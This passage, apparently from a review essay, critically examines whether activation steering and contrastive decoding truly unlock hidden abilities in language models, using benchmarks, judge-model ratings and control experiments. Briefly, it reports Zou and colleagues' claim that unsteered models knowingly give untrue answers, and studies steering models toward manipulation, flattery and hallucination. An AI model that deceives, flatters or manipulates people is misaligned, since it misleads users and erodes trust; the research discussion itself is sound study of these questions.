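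The multiple-choice scores, which don't depend on a judge, rose much less, by 0.2 to 5.6 points. LLaMA-7B also did better with example questions and answers in its prompt than with steering, so ordinary prompting could produce at least some of the improvement that steering did.

Li, Patel and colleagues argue that the model contains information that its answers don't reflect, because the probes were about 40 points more accurate than the answers, with the best probe judging 83.3 per cent of answers correctly. But a probe only has to decide whether a given answer is true, which guessing gets right half the time, and these probes were trained on TruthfulQA's own labels. Better evidence comes from applying the same vectors, without adjustment, to other multiple-choice questions. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 35.7 to 40.2 per cent on MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and from 46.6 to 51.3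 per cent on questions that people had typed into Google. The answers were already written, so a tidier format can't explain those gains.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Steering with a fixed vector, made by comparing activations under instructions to answer truthfully and untruthfully, raised LLaMA-2-13B-Chat's accuracy from 35.9 to 42.4 per cent. A second method computed a new vector for each question by running the model on it with both instructions and taking the difference in activations. This raised accuracy to 54.0 per cent but took more than three times as much computing. The smaller 7B version went from 31.0 per cent to 34.1 with the fixed vector and to 47.9 with the second method.

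Zou and colleagues conclude that the unsteered models knowingly give answers that contradict what they hold to be true, and call this dishonesty. A simpler explanation is that the standard test picks the answer the model rates as the most likely text, and popular misconceptions are likely text. The test doesn't ask the model which answer is true. When the researchers asked the 13B model to rate the truth of each answer in words, its accuracy rose from 35.9 to 50.3 per cent without steering, about four fifths of the best gain from steering. The 70B model's accuracy rose from 29.9 to 59.2 per cent. The 7B model barely improved when asked, reaching 32.2 per cent, so for that model steering produced a gain that asking did not.

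Gains were smaller in later tests on other tasks. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) applied inference-time intervention and the standard subtraction recipe to three newer models and tested them on five sets of commonsense and school math questions. Both methods raised average accuracy by 1.5 to 3 points. Qwen3-8B's average, for example, rose from 78.6 per cent to 80.2 with one method and 80.6 with the other.

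Feng and colleagues also found that changing a single number in one attention head of LLaMA2-7B-Chat raised accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 70.5 to 74.5 per cent, more than steering the whole head did. This was the best of about 32 numbers they tried in that head. In their example, a question whose correct answer was yes, the change made the token "yes" more probable and "no" less probable. If it does the same on every question, it would help any model that answers "no" too often, whether or not the model understands the questions better.

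### Steering towards reasoning

Solving a math problem takes several correct steps in a row, while truthfulness depends on which answer the model gives. Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025), in *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, looked for a direction that represents good reasoning in general. Their positive examples were tasks the model had solved. For negative examples they tried wrong answers and strings of 75 random characters, since the opposite of reasoning is hard to define. They added the resulting vector at the middle layer.

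Højer and colleagues tested two small models, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B, on sentences such as "John gave the groceries to", where the model has to supply the right name. They tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on short deduction puzzles and the math problems in GSM8K. All three models improved, but the researchers call the gains for Pythia slight, and they plot accuracy against steering strength without giving exact figures for any model.

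In one GSM8K problem, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. Mistral added 2 and ½ and answered 2.5 without steering, but when steered it first worked out that half of two bolts is one, and correctly answered 3. On a different problem, the same kind of steering at another strength changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

The GSM8K gain came at a negative strength, which would mean steering away from correct reasoning. That may be harmless, because the method used to extract the direction (principal component analysis) doesn't determine which end corresponds to correct reasoning. It is a bigger problem that the researchers compared strengths on the test questions themselves. The accuracy curve was jagged, so the best score is partly luck. A vector from the deduction puzzles helped on GSM8K almost exactly as much as GSM8K's own vector. Both vectors may capture something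 general about reasoning, as Højer and colleagues suggest, or the model's answers may improve under many different disturbances.

Steering a model to reflect less produced much larger gains. With greedy decoding and a limit of 4,096 tokens, Zhuang and colleagues raised their model's MATH500 score from 60.8 to 78.4 per cent. Average answer length fell from 1,547 words to 1,008, and words that signal reflection fell from 39 to 11 per answer. Asking for less reflection in the prompt gave a score of 67.2 per cent. Steering in the opposite direction lowered accuracy, which supports the idea that the vector controls reflection.

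The model could already solve these extra problems, but steering may mostly have helped it finish in time. An answer that reaches the token limit has no final result and counts as wrong. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, steering added 32 points (from 18.2 to 50.4) instead of 18. Zhuang and colleagues didn't test a limit long enough for every answer to finish. The unsteered score also looks low. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.4 per cent for the same model on the same benchmark, sampled at temperature 0.6 with an even shorter limit. The judge model used to compare those answers with the key may have been more lenient than an exact match, but a gap of more than 30 points suggests that greedy decoding was a poor baseline here.

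### A base model steered with help from a reasoning model

The main subject of Venhoff and colleagues' paper is what a base model lacks compared with a reasoning model made from it. They studied reasoning models made by reinforcement learning and by distillation, which trains a model to imitate solutions written by a stronger one. Their experiment had three stages:

1. A small network sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories, based on its activations. Another model then named them, for example "Problem Decomposition" or "Performing Calculations".
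2. For each category, the researchers trained one steering vector for the base model. They ran the base model over the reasoning model's solutions to 9,794 questions and found the points where it would have chosen a different next token. Training adjusted the vectors to make the reasoning model's token more likely there. A second small network learned how strongly to apply each vector.
3. On a new question, both models read the same text. If they agree on the next token, the program uses it. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activations select a category, the program adds that category's vector to the base model's activations, and the base model picks the token.

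Venhoff and colleagues call this combination a hybrid. They measured how much of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model it closed. With Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, for instance, the base model scored 69.5 per cent, the hybrid 95.5 and the reasoning model 97.2, so the hybrid closed 94 per cent of the gap (26.0 of 27.7 points). They used greedy decoding for the base model and the hybrid, and sampled the reasoning models at temperature 0.6. The table uses the 2026 version of the paper.

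| Base model | Training of the reasoning model | GSM8K: base / hybrid / reasoning | Gap recovered | MATH500: base / hybrid / reasoning | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 25.0 / 43.2 / 47.0 | 83% | 27.3 / 36.2 / 36.6 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 51.9 / 68.1 / 74.7 | 71% | 39.1 / 55.2 / 58.6 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 71.5 / 90.7 / 93.4 | 88% | 63.9 / 75.7 / 87.6 | 50% |
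| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 69.5 / 95.5 / 97.2 | 94% | 61.1 / 81.8 / 95.8 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation | 74.0 / 73.5 / 90.8 | −3% | 66.5 / 68.1 / 93.4 | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 45.6 / 44.0 / 94.3 | −3% | 32.3 / 33.1 / 94.0 | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distillation | 77.3 / 81.7 / 97.2 | 22% | 63.4 / 69.5 / 97.0 | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 69.4 / 78.4 / 97.6 | 32% | 61.0 / 66.4 / 97.5 | 15% |

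On average, the hybrids recovered 84 per cent of the gap on GSM8K and 72 per cent on MATH500 for models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 12 and 10 per cent for distilled ones. The two rows for Qwen2.5-32B are the best comparison because they share a base model and the two reasoning models score about equally well.

Venhoff and colleagues explain the difference by what each kind of training can teach. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so it mostly strengthens what the model already does occasionally and teaches it when to do it. A distilled model copies a teacher that may reason in ways the base model never learned, and no vector can bring those out. The larger distilled pairs recovered more, perhaps because larger base models already know more of the teacher's methods. But the researchers accept that their vectors may have been worse for the distilled models.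 The distilled models also diverge more from their base models, which makes the difference harder to cover with a few fixed vectors. On MATH500, the program had to steer 23 per cent of tokens for the distilled 32B pair and 12 per cent for the other.

### How much of the hybrid's ability is the base model's own

According to the paper's title, the base model knows how to reason and the reasoning model knows when to. In one problem, the hybrid got a maximum of 1, wrote that this seemed too low, tried specific values and found the correct answer, 17. The base model generated those steps, but the reasoning model processed the text as it was written and influenced where they appeared.

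Much of the gain depends on where the vectors are applied and which ones are used. Venhoff and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 1.5B and 32B models trained by reinforcement learning, applying the vectors at random positions. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 77 per cent to −8 per cent for the smaller model and 28 per cent for the larger. When they instead chose the category at random, the share was 20 to 28 per cent. Replacing the trained vectors with random directions made both models perform worse than they did without steering.

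A disagreement between the two models also marks the exact token at which a better solver of this particular problem would do something else, which is more specific than a general reminder to check one's work. A student whose tutor taps the table just before each mistake will get more problems right, but the score will then reflect the tutor's knowledge as well as the student's. Venhoff and colleagues point out that a handful of vectors, used on a small share of tokens, can't contain the answers. This rules out copying, but the steered model could still be receiving this kind of guidance.

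The vectors were also trained on the reasoning model's tokens. About half of the training questions came from the same collection as MATH500, though none were test problems. So the vectors may add some skill at this type of problem, in addition to bringing out any skill the model already had.

The unsteered base models may also have been handicapped by their prompt, which contained only the question and "A:", while the reasoning models were told to reason step by step. With the bare prompt, Qwen2.5-32B scored slightly lower than Qwen2.5-7B on both benchmarks, although it has more than four times as many weights. A better prompt would probably close part of the gap for the 32B model without any steering. The base model and the hybrid had the same prompt, so the gain is real, but some of it may come from getting the model to write out its working.

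Power sampling gives a rough idea of what a base model can do alone. Karan and Du's sampler raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH500 from 62.8 per cent with low-temperature sampling to 70.6 per cent, using much more computing but no second model. The hybrid raised it from 63.9 to 75.7 per cent. If the two tests are comparable, the base model can achieve around two thirds of the hybrid's gain alone, and the rest may depend on the reasoning model's help.

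### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Researchers can also train a steering vector directly on an answer key. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) started with a vector of zeros at one layer, kept the model's weights fixed, and used reinforcement learning to adjust the vector so that the model got more answers right. This only loosely counts as a gain without learning, because the vector itself is trained. But the vector contains so few numbers that the researchers could work out what it does.

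Sinii and colleagues trained one vector at a time for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested them on six math benchmarks at temperature 1. For the Qwen model, the vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the unsteered model and a fully trained one. Although a last-layer vector favours the same tokens at every position, they found that it mainly affected the first token of the answer, where it made "To" much more likely.

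They then removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt, so that every answer continued from that word. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points both with greedy decoding and at temperature 1, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. An answer that begins with "To" probably continues with something like "solve this problem" and a series of steps, whereas other openings may lead straight to a guess. For the Llama model the favoured word was "Step", and adding it worked better than the vector under greedy decoding, perhaps because the vector keeps acting after the first token, when it is no longer useful.

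These gains show that the models could solve more problems than they usually did. But the gains come largely from how the answer opens, and changing the prompt could have produced most of them.

Vectors at earlier layers had additional effects. One layer further back, the vector for the Qwen model still promoted "To", but it also promoted symbols that begin a new line or a comment in computer code. It favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution", which may keep the model from finishing too soon. The vector acted mainly through the part of the last layer that processes each token separately, and hardly changed which earlier tokens the model drew on.

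At temperature 1, no single vector matched a set of vectors trained together at all layers, but several did under greedy decoding. Part of the full set's advantage therefore seems to come from sharpening the token probabilities, which greedy decoding does anyway.

Steering vectors can transfer between related models, but not always, so they don't encode a universal direction for reasoning. When Sinii and colleagues moved full sets of vectors between models, those from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave its Instruct version 94 per cent of the gain from its own vectors. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct perform worse than it did without steering.

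### Directions for correctness

If a direction in a model's activations indicates whether its reasoning is on the right track, steering along it might improve the reasoning directly, rather than by changing the model's format or habits. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a model of 3 million weights, trained from scratch on a number puzzle. The model gets six numbers and has to combine some of them to reach a target. With 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, for example, it can multiply 10 by 50 and subtract 75. If a step puts the target out of reach, the model can go back by using a special token. A program can check after every step whether the target is still within reach.

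Probes predicted from the activations whether an attempt would succeed. Given one successful and one failed attempt, a probe ranked the successful one higher about 94 per cent of the time by the end of the attempt, and more often than chance early on. The researchers then built steering vectors in three ways: from the probes, from the difference between average activations in correct and incorrect attempts, and by training a vector to make correct final answers more likely.

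None of the steering vectors reliably helped. Tests on 256 held-out problems varied which attention heads were steered, and no setting corrected more than five answers. Subtraction vectors corrected five and spoiled four, directly trained vectors corrected five and spoiled three, and probe vectors applied to all 22 heads corrected three and spoiled seven. Another test, on 512 held-out problems, compared steering once, steering before every calculation, and steering at additional points after each step. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

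A probe can succeed where steering fails because the activations it reads may only record how well an attempt is going. Late in an attempt, the text already contains a good deal of evidence about whether the attempt has worked, and a probe can detect this from activations that play no part in choosing the next step. Changing those activations would not change the reasoning.

These tests are too small to rule out a gain of a point or two, which is about what Feng and colleagues found on larger models. They do rule out, for this model, anything like the gains of 10 points or more in the other experiments. But the model had trained only on this puzzle, always in the same format and with examples of when to go back, so it had only one way to answer. A general-purpose model has many ways of answering a math question, some of them bad, and steering can move it from a bad one to a better one.

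## Activation steering scored by judge models and human raters

Explanations and fairy tales have no answer key, so much of the evidence on activation steering comes from ratings. Xu's analogy vector is the clearest case of ratings rising on every criterion. It raised Gemma-2-9B-IT's scores for analogy quality, fluency and instruction-following (here, addressing the question).

Xu tested seven chat models from three families, with 2 to 32 billion weights. The table shows the judge's average scores, out of 5, for unsteered answers, steered answers, and unsteered answers to a prompt that asked for an analogy.

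| Model | Analogy: unsteered / steered / prompted | Fluency | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.88 / 3.30 / 3.96 | 3.32 / 3.84 / 4.35 | 3.29 / 3.70 / 4.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.74 / 3.53 / 4.38 | 3.96 / 4.31 / 4.66 | 3.93 / 4.23 / 4.64 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2.62 / 3.47 / 4.48 | 4.08 / 4.55 / 4.72 | 4.05 / 4.48 / 4.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.79 / 3.03 / 3.58 | 3.32 / 3.25 / 3.99 | 3.24 / 3.15 / 3.88 |
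| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.85 / 3.21 / 3.69 | 3.28 / 3.61 / 3.91 | 3.28 / 3.50 / 3.90 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 2.66 / 3.46 / 4.24 | 3.55 / 4.19 / 4.45 | 3.53 / 3.97 / 4.43 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 2.62 / 2.98 / 4.36 | 3.62 / 3.74 / 4.49 | 3.61 / 3.73 / 4.51 |

Steering improved six of the seven models on all three criteria. Llama-3.1-8B gained on analogies but lost slightly on the other two. Random vectors did not help, so the gain depends on this particular direction. But asking for an analogy scored higher than steering for every model on every criterion.

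### Analogies that the prompt ruled out

Xu describes the prompt for the steered and unsteered answers as neutral, but the printed examples include requests for "accurate technical terminology" and for a description "in literal terms". Asked to describe pH measurement in literal terms, the unsteered Qwen-2.5-14B defined pH and explained the electrode in a pH meter. The steered model told the reader to imagine a swimming pool. This ignored the request for literal terms, yet steering raised the model's average instruction-following score from 3.53 to 3.97. The judge's instructions covered only whether an answer addressed the original question, so an answer on the right topic in the wrong style could still get full marks.

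An unsteered answer that did exactly what the user wanted lost marks for containing no analogy. Xu combines the three scores with a harmonic mean, so a single low score sharply reduces the result. Judging by Gemma-2-9B's averages, the analogy score alone accounts for about two thirds of the rise in the model's combined score.

Accuracy was not one of the criteria. One prompt asked how pain-relieving creams affect internal pain. The unsteered Gemma-2-9B replied that the skin keeps most of the drug out, so little reaches the organs. The steered version compared internal pain to a fire in the stomach and claimed that internal pain signals go straight to the brain, while creams block pain at the spinal cord. In fact, most pain signals from internal organs pass through the spinal cord, and these creams act mainly near the skin. One example can't show that steering made the answers less accurate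 in general, but a general drop in accuracy would not have shown up in the judge's three scores.

### Better writing or a halo effect

The rise in fluency might be real. An everyday comparison can read more smoothly than a list of technical terms, and the prompted answers, which contained the most analogies, also got the highest fluency scores. It might also be a halo effect, where a rater who likes one quality of an answer scores its other qualities higher too.

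The scoring procedure made a halo effect likely. The judge model produced all three scores in one call, starting with analogy quality, so that score could influence the later one for fluency. The model generated its reasons last, too late to affect the scores.

The judge doesn't seem to have scored the criteria independently. Its averages for fluency and instruction-following are almost the same throughout the table, and never differ by more than 0.08 for unsteered answers. It also gave the unsteered answers between 2.62 and 2.88 for analogy quality, although its scale defined 1 as a purely literal or technical answer. The 15 human raters used the same scale on answers from three of the models to 30 of the prompts. They gave the unsteered answers an average of 1.32, the steered ones 3.16 and the prompted ones 3.80. They ranked the three conditions in the same order as the judge, but saw a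 larger effect of steering on analogies. The judge seems to have credited well-written literal answers for analogies they didn't contain, and it could just as easily have overrated the fluency of answers that did contain analogies.

Llama-3.1-8B's scores are some evidence against a pure halo effect, because fluency fell while analogy rose. But fluency fell by only 0.07, about one standard error. Human ratings of fluency, or a separate call to the judge for each criterion, would help settle the question.

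### The same direction in base models

Xu also looked for the analogy direction in the base version of each model, before its training as a chatbot, and found one every time. With the direction added, the base versions of Gemma-2 had combined scores of only 1.36 to 1.88 even at the best layer, compared with 3.52 to 3.90 for the chat versions. The base versions of Qwen-2.5 reached 2.57 to 3.05, close to the 3.14 to 3.23 of their chat versions. Qwen's developers mixed instructions and answers into its early training and Gemma's did not, so Xu concludes that exposure to instructions is what lets the direction affect the text.

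The combined score is a poor test of this idea. Gemma's base models scored about 1.2 for instruction-following whether or not Xu steered them, so even perfect marks for analogies and fluency would give a harmonic mean of only 2.4. Xu accepts that the experiment can't fully distinguish an inactive direction from a model that doesn't answer questions.

The change in next-token probabilities under steering is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a judge. Xu measured it with KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. It never exceeded 0.018 in the base version of Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.094 in the chat version. But it was only 0.004 in the chat version of Qwen-2.5-32B, and Xu takes this as a sign that the direction was already fully connected to the output. If a small shift can mean either that a direction is inactive or that it is already in use, this measurement can't show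 which is true.

### Emotional style, rated by people

In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center had people rate the clarity of steered text directly. They steered a variant of Meta's Llama 3 8B towards six emotions. They computed the vectors from labelled Reddit comments and added them at every layer, at seven strengths from 0.05 to 0.35. The model answered 19 prompts, such as a request for a fairy tale or a letter to one's parents. Each of 190 participants read all 48 texts for one prompt and rated each text's emotions and comprehensibility from 0 to 7, which produced over 7,000 ratings.

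The table gives the average comprehensibility for three of the emotions. The last column shows how much disgust readers perceived in the texts steered towards disgust.

| Strength | Comprehensibility: anger | Comprehensibility: disgust | Comprehensibility: fear | Perceived disgust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unsteered) | 5.91 | 5.83 | 5.79 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 5.90 | 5.86 | 5.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.10 | 5.79 | 5.87 | 5.84 | 1.32 |
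| 0.15 | 5.66 | 5.70 | 5.69 | 1.98 |
| 0.20 | 5.58 | 4.97 | 5.43 | 3.21 |
| 0.25 | 5.16 | 4.66 | 5.22 | 4.54 |
| 0.30 | 5.00 | 3.47 | 4.90 | 4.60 |
| 0.35 | 4.10 | 2.77 | 4.11 | 4.86 |

No steered setting in the table clearly beat the unsteered one. The largest gain, for fear at a strength of 0.10, is 0.05 points. That is smaller than the 0.12-point difference between the averages in the unsteered row, where participants rated the same texts in all three columns. Comprehensibility fell steeply with strong steering towards surprise, but only slightly for joy and sadness. Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of around 0.15 because it preserves clarity, but they do not claim that it improves clarity.

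These results don't directly contradict Xu's. An analogy might make a text clearer, but there is no obvious reason an angry or disgusted tone would. The results do show that a vector can strongly and noticeably change a text's manner while its clarity stays the same or falls.

Diallo and colleagues also recommend automatic scoring as a substitute for human judgments of quality, citing an average correlation of 0.776. But that correlation is between human ratings of emotional intensity and those of an emotion classifier. It was calculated only from the averages at each of eight steering strengths, so any two measures that rise steadily with strength would correlate well. The model that wrote the texts also judged their comprehensibility, though its scores began to fall at about the same strength as the human ones.

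### AxBench and the wider record

AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether a method can make a model include a given concept in its answers to ordinary requests. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 2 on the concept, relevance to the request and fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. An answer that doesn't mention the concept therefore scores zero, however good it is otherwise. Under AxBench's template for writing prompts, the concept should appear even if it "seems out of context". A higher score shows better control, but it doesn't show whether a user would prefer the answer.

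Prompting beat every activation method in AxBench's original tests. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that some newer methods now beat prompting on AxBench's overall score. They compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 chat models, measuring concept expression and eleven possible side effects, including changes in relevance, fluency, accuracy on exam questions and math, social bias, and refusals of harmless requests. Any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects on average.

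The average weights all eleven measures equally, which is debatable. Yang and colleagues drew the weights at random a million times, and in more than 99.8 per cent of the draws no other method beat prompting on both counts. When they drew weights that concentrated on a few measures, the figure fell to 89 per cent for the smaller model and 92 per cent for the larger. A user who cares about only one or two side effects might reasonably choose a different method.

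In one test, on English requests to Gemma-2-2B sampled at temperature 1, a written prompt raised the concept score by 0.96 points, lowered relevance by 0.11 and barely affected fluency. A-PSR, a recent method that trains its vectors and varies their strength from token to token, raised the concept score by 1.31 but lowered relevance by 0.48 and fluency by 0.07. The plain difference of averages, essentially Xu's method, raised the concept score by only 0.31 and lowered both relevance and fluency by about 0.26.

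That loss of fluency is 13 per cent of the scale, whereas Xu reported a gain of the same size for the same model and kind of vector. The two studies used different layers and very different concepts, and analogies may suit explanations better than an arbitrary concept suits an arbitrary request. But Yang and colleagues' judge scored fluency with a separate prompt that told it to ignore everything else, which makes a halo effect in Xu's scores more plausible.

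Steering can also have good side effects. Some weak vectors raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MMLU, a test with an answer key, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. If any small disturbance had helped, the reversed vectors should have helped too. Yang and colleagues suggest that the concepts these vectors represent overlap with the ability MMLU measures.

Activation methods did better against prompting in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method removes from the steering vector whatever the target concept shares with other concepts, such as a common topic or writing style. It scored lower than prompting on AxBench, with 0.78 against 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B, but higher on personality traits, emotions and truthfulness for all three models tested. After 20 turns of conversation, 80 per cent of the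 steered replies from Qwen3-8B were both fluent and on the chosen concept, against 71 per cent with a system prompt, although this test covered only five concepts.

Twenty-three people rated 296 of the AxBench answers from Xenos and colleagues' study and ranked the five methods in the same order as the judge. They used the judge's criteria, including how well each answer expressed the concept, so their agreement shows that the judge applied those criteria much as people would, but not that people liked the steered answers better. Yang and colleagues cite a check of AxBench's original judge in which its scores correlated with human scores at 0.58, about the same as people's scores correlated with one another (0.57).

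### Why scores peak and then collapse

Increasing the steering strength usually makes the target trait more noticeable, then degrades the text, and finally weakens the trait itself. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from talking like a pirate to being manipulative. Trait scores rose at low strengths, peaked and then fell. Coherence and relevance, which their judge scored in separate calls, fell from the start.

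Weak steering makes certain continuations slightly more likely, and the rest of the network can still turn the altered activations into sensible text. Strong steering probably changes them too much for that. At twice the usual strength, an early version of Xu's vector made Gemma-2-9B write "imagine" repeatedly. About a tenth of that vector pointed towards the word itself. Removing that part prevented most of the repetition, but the model's scores still collapsed. The score for the trait eventually falls too, because text that only repeats "imagine" contains no analogy.

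The useful range of steering strengths differs between models. Gemma's scores collapsed above a strength of 1, while Qwen's were still rising at 2, the highest strength Xu tried. The effect of a given strength also depends on the language. Yang and colleagues chose a strength in English and kept it for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Outputs steered with the plain difference of averages expressed the concepts about as strongly as in English, but their fluency loss more than doubled, from 0.26 to 0.58.

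As steering gets stronger, a combined score can peak well after the text has started to get worse. In Diallo and colleagues' ratings for disgust, the harmonic mean of perceived disgust and comprehensibility is 1.3 without steering, 2.9 at a strength of 0.15, 4.6 at 0.25 and 3.5 at 0.35. Someone who tuned the strength by this score would choose 0.25, where comprehensibility has dropped from 5.83 to 4.66.

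### Choosing the strength by the judge's score

Experimenters usually test steering at several layers and strengths and report the best result, but they test the unsteered model only once. This can inflate the measured gain through luck, as happened with the unequal tuning of min-p, or by selecting a setting that exploits a bias in the judge.

Luck probably contributed little to Xu's main result. Xu chose the layer on separate prompts but seems to have chosen among five steering strengths on the test prompts. If all five were equally good, picking the highest-scoring one would add about 0.07 points on average, given a standard error of 0.06. Gemma-2-9B's combined score rose by far more, 0.71 points. Llama-3.1-8B's rose by only 0.15, so luck could account for a large part of that gain.

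In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) measured how much selecting the steering settings inflated the results. Raj steered four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights towards and away from seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal, and scored them by the probability they gave to one of two prepared answers. Raj considered only steering strengths that kept the estimated loss on three tests of knowledge and common sense within a limit, then fixed every setting and tested it on new questions. The average shift in behaviour was 12.5 percentage points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 on the new ones, so selection had hardly inflated it.

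The limits on side effects held up less well. With a limit of one percentage point, steering was possible in only 24 of 56 cases, and 9 of those 24 kept both the shift in behaviour and the limit on new questions. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 cases kept both. Raj's rule required the data to rule out a loss above the limit, so some failures may reflect small samples rather than real damage.

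Testing on new questions can't reveal a bias in the judge, since the same judge will make the same mistake on them. Suppose that steering lowers the true quality of an explanation from 4.0 to 3.7, but the judge adds 0.7 points for vivid comparisons. The score rises to 4.4, and the experimenter reports a gain of 0.4 on both old and new questions. Searching over steering strengths makes this worse, because it favours the strength with the largest bonus. Xu acknowledges that the judge may reward surface signs of analogy and that steered answers may overuse them.

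Tuning also complicates comparisons with prompting. Xenos and colleagues tuned the steering strength and two other settings for each concept, but they did not tune their prompt, which was one short instruction. Using the same values of those two settings for every concept lowered their AxBench scores by 0.14 to 0.19 points. They checked their choices on held-out prompts, so the tuning may bring a real benefit, but revising the prompt for each concept might have improved its scores as much.

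### Default manner and ability

Most of these gains are changes in how a model writes by default. Gemma-2-9B could already explain things by analogy, and did so better when asked to than when steered. Its unsteered answers contained few analogies because the prompt had called for technical answers. The steering vector changed that habit, so it revealed a latent capability only in the weak sense that the model could do something it wasn't doing.

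Unsteered text already has a mood. In Diallo and colleagues' study, readers rated joy higher than any other emotion in the unsteered texts, at an average of 2.57 out of 7, and steering raised it to 4.63 at most. Changing the mood also changed what the texts were about, so whether steering improved them depends on what the reader wanted. Asked about a typical family in the 1980s, the unsteered model described neon clothes and spaghetti dinners. Steered towards anger, it described children in hand-me-downs and a mother who couldn't afford a washing machine.

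A higher score for a trait can even mean a worse answer. One of Bas and Novak's traits was hallucination, or making things up, and steering raised its score by more than 60 points out of 100 compared with prompting for it. Steering also matched or slightly beat prompting on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 for the same model), but did far worse at imitating public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1). Bas and Novak conclude that steering can bring out dispositions but can't supply facts. However, the model already had the facts, since it used them when prompted, so steering was evidently a poor way to draw on them.

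Steering can also improve a model's manner while reducing its ability. In Raj's experiments, settings that lowered scores on the three protected tests by no more than three points still lowered scores on GSM8K math problems by an average of 10 points. That test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases, but someone reading the answers for flattery would not have noticed it. The change in behaviour also did not always carry over to free writing, where a judge model found more hallucination in answers steered in either direction than in unsteered ones.

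Ratings would be better evidence of hidden ability if steering produced answers that no reasonable prompt could. Xenos and colleagues come closest to showing this with their results on truthfulness. They had two judge models rate answers to TruthfulQA, then multiplied the share rated true by the share rated informative. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.8 unsteered, 58.7 with a prompt and 80.3 with steering. Gemma-2-9B scored 79.5, 71.9 and 92.2 in the same three conditions. The prompt lowered Gemma's score, so it was a weak comparison, and a better prompt might have closed much of the gap.

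## Control experiments that take away the supposed cause

A higher score doesn't show which part of a steering method caused it, because most methods change several things at once. Contrastive decoding, for example, usually comes with a plausibility constraint, and a steering vector disturbs the activations as well as moving them in a particular direction. A control experiment keeps everything about a method except the part that supposedly causes the gain. If the gain remains, something else must be producing it. Researchers have run these controls most thoroughly for contrastive decoding in models that take images as input.

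### Three methods and two tests

Models that describe images often mention objects that aren't there. One common explanation is that they rely too much on which objects usually appear together. Contrastive decoding is meant to correct this by running the same model twice, once normally and once on a damaged input that should make it guess more. The program then moves away from the damaged run's prediction, using the contrast formula with a = 1. Three widely used methods damage the input in different ways:

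- Visual contrastive decoding adds random noise to the image.
- Instruction contrastive decoding puts a misleading instruction before the prompt.
- Self-introspective decoding discards the most important visual tokens (the pieces into which the model divides an image) after the early layers and keeps the least important.

All three also use a plausibility constraint, normally with a cutoff of one tenth.

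POPE tests such methods with 27,000 yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a chair in the image?". Half of the questions name an object that is in the image, and the other half name one that isn't. The absent objects are either random, common in general, or likely to appear alongside the objects in the image. CHAIR compares the objects mentioned in captions with those that people have labelled in the image. Its main score, CHAIR-S, is the percentage of captions with at least one invented object, so lower is better.

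### A push towards "yes"

In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang give two explanations for the gains on POPE, neither of which involves seeing the picture better. One is that the contrast makes the model answer "yes" more often, whatever the picture shows. With greedy decoding, the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to only 39.2 per cent of one set of questions, although half of the correct answers were "yes". The noisy-image contrast raised this to 46.4 per cent, and accuracy rose from 87.1 to 88.6 per cent. On another set, the model already answered "yes" too often, to 54.0 per cent of the questions. The contrast raised this to 63.3 per cent, and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.0 per cent.

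Given a noisy image, the model mostly answered "no" instead of inventing objects, so moving away from that prediction favours "yes". If this shift is what improves accuracy, other ways of getting more "yes" answers should improve it too. On the first set of questions, Yin and colleagues added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and accuracy rose to 87.6 per cent. Changing close calls to "yes" raised it to 89.6 per cent, higher than the contrast with the noisy image did.

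The other explanation is the plausibility constraint, which matters when the unsteered answers are sampled at temperature 1. In one example, the model is asked about a cell phone that isn't in the picture. It gives "no" a probability of 91.2 per cent, so sampling produces the wrong answer, "yes", the other 8.8 per cent of the time. The constraint here removes any answer with a probability below 9.12 per cent, which leaves only "no".

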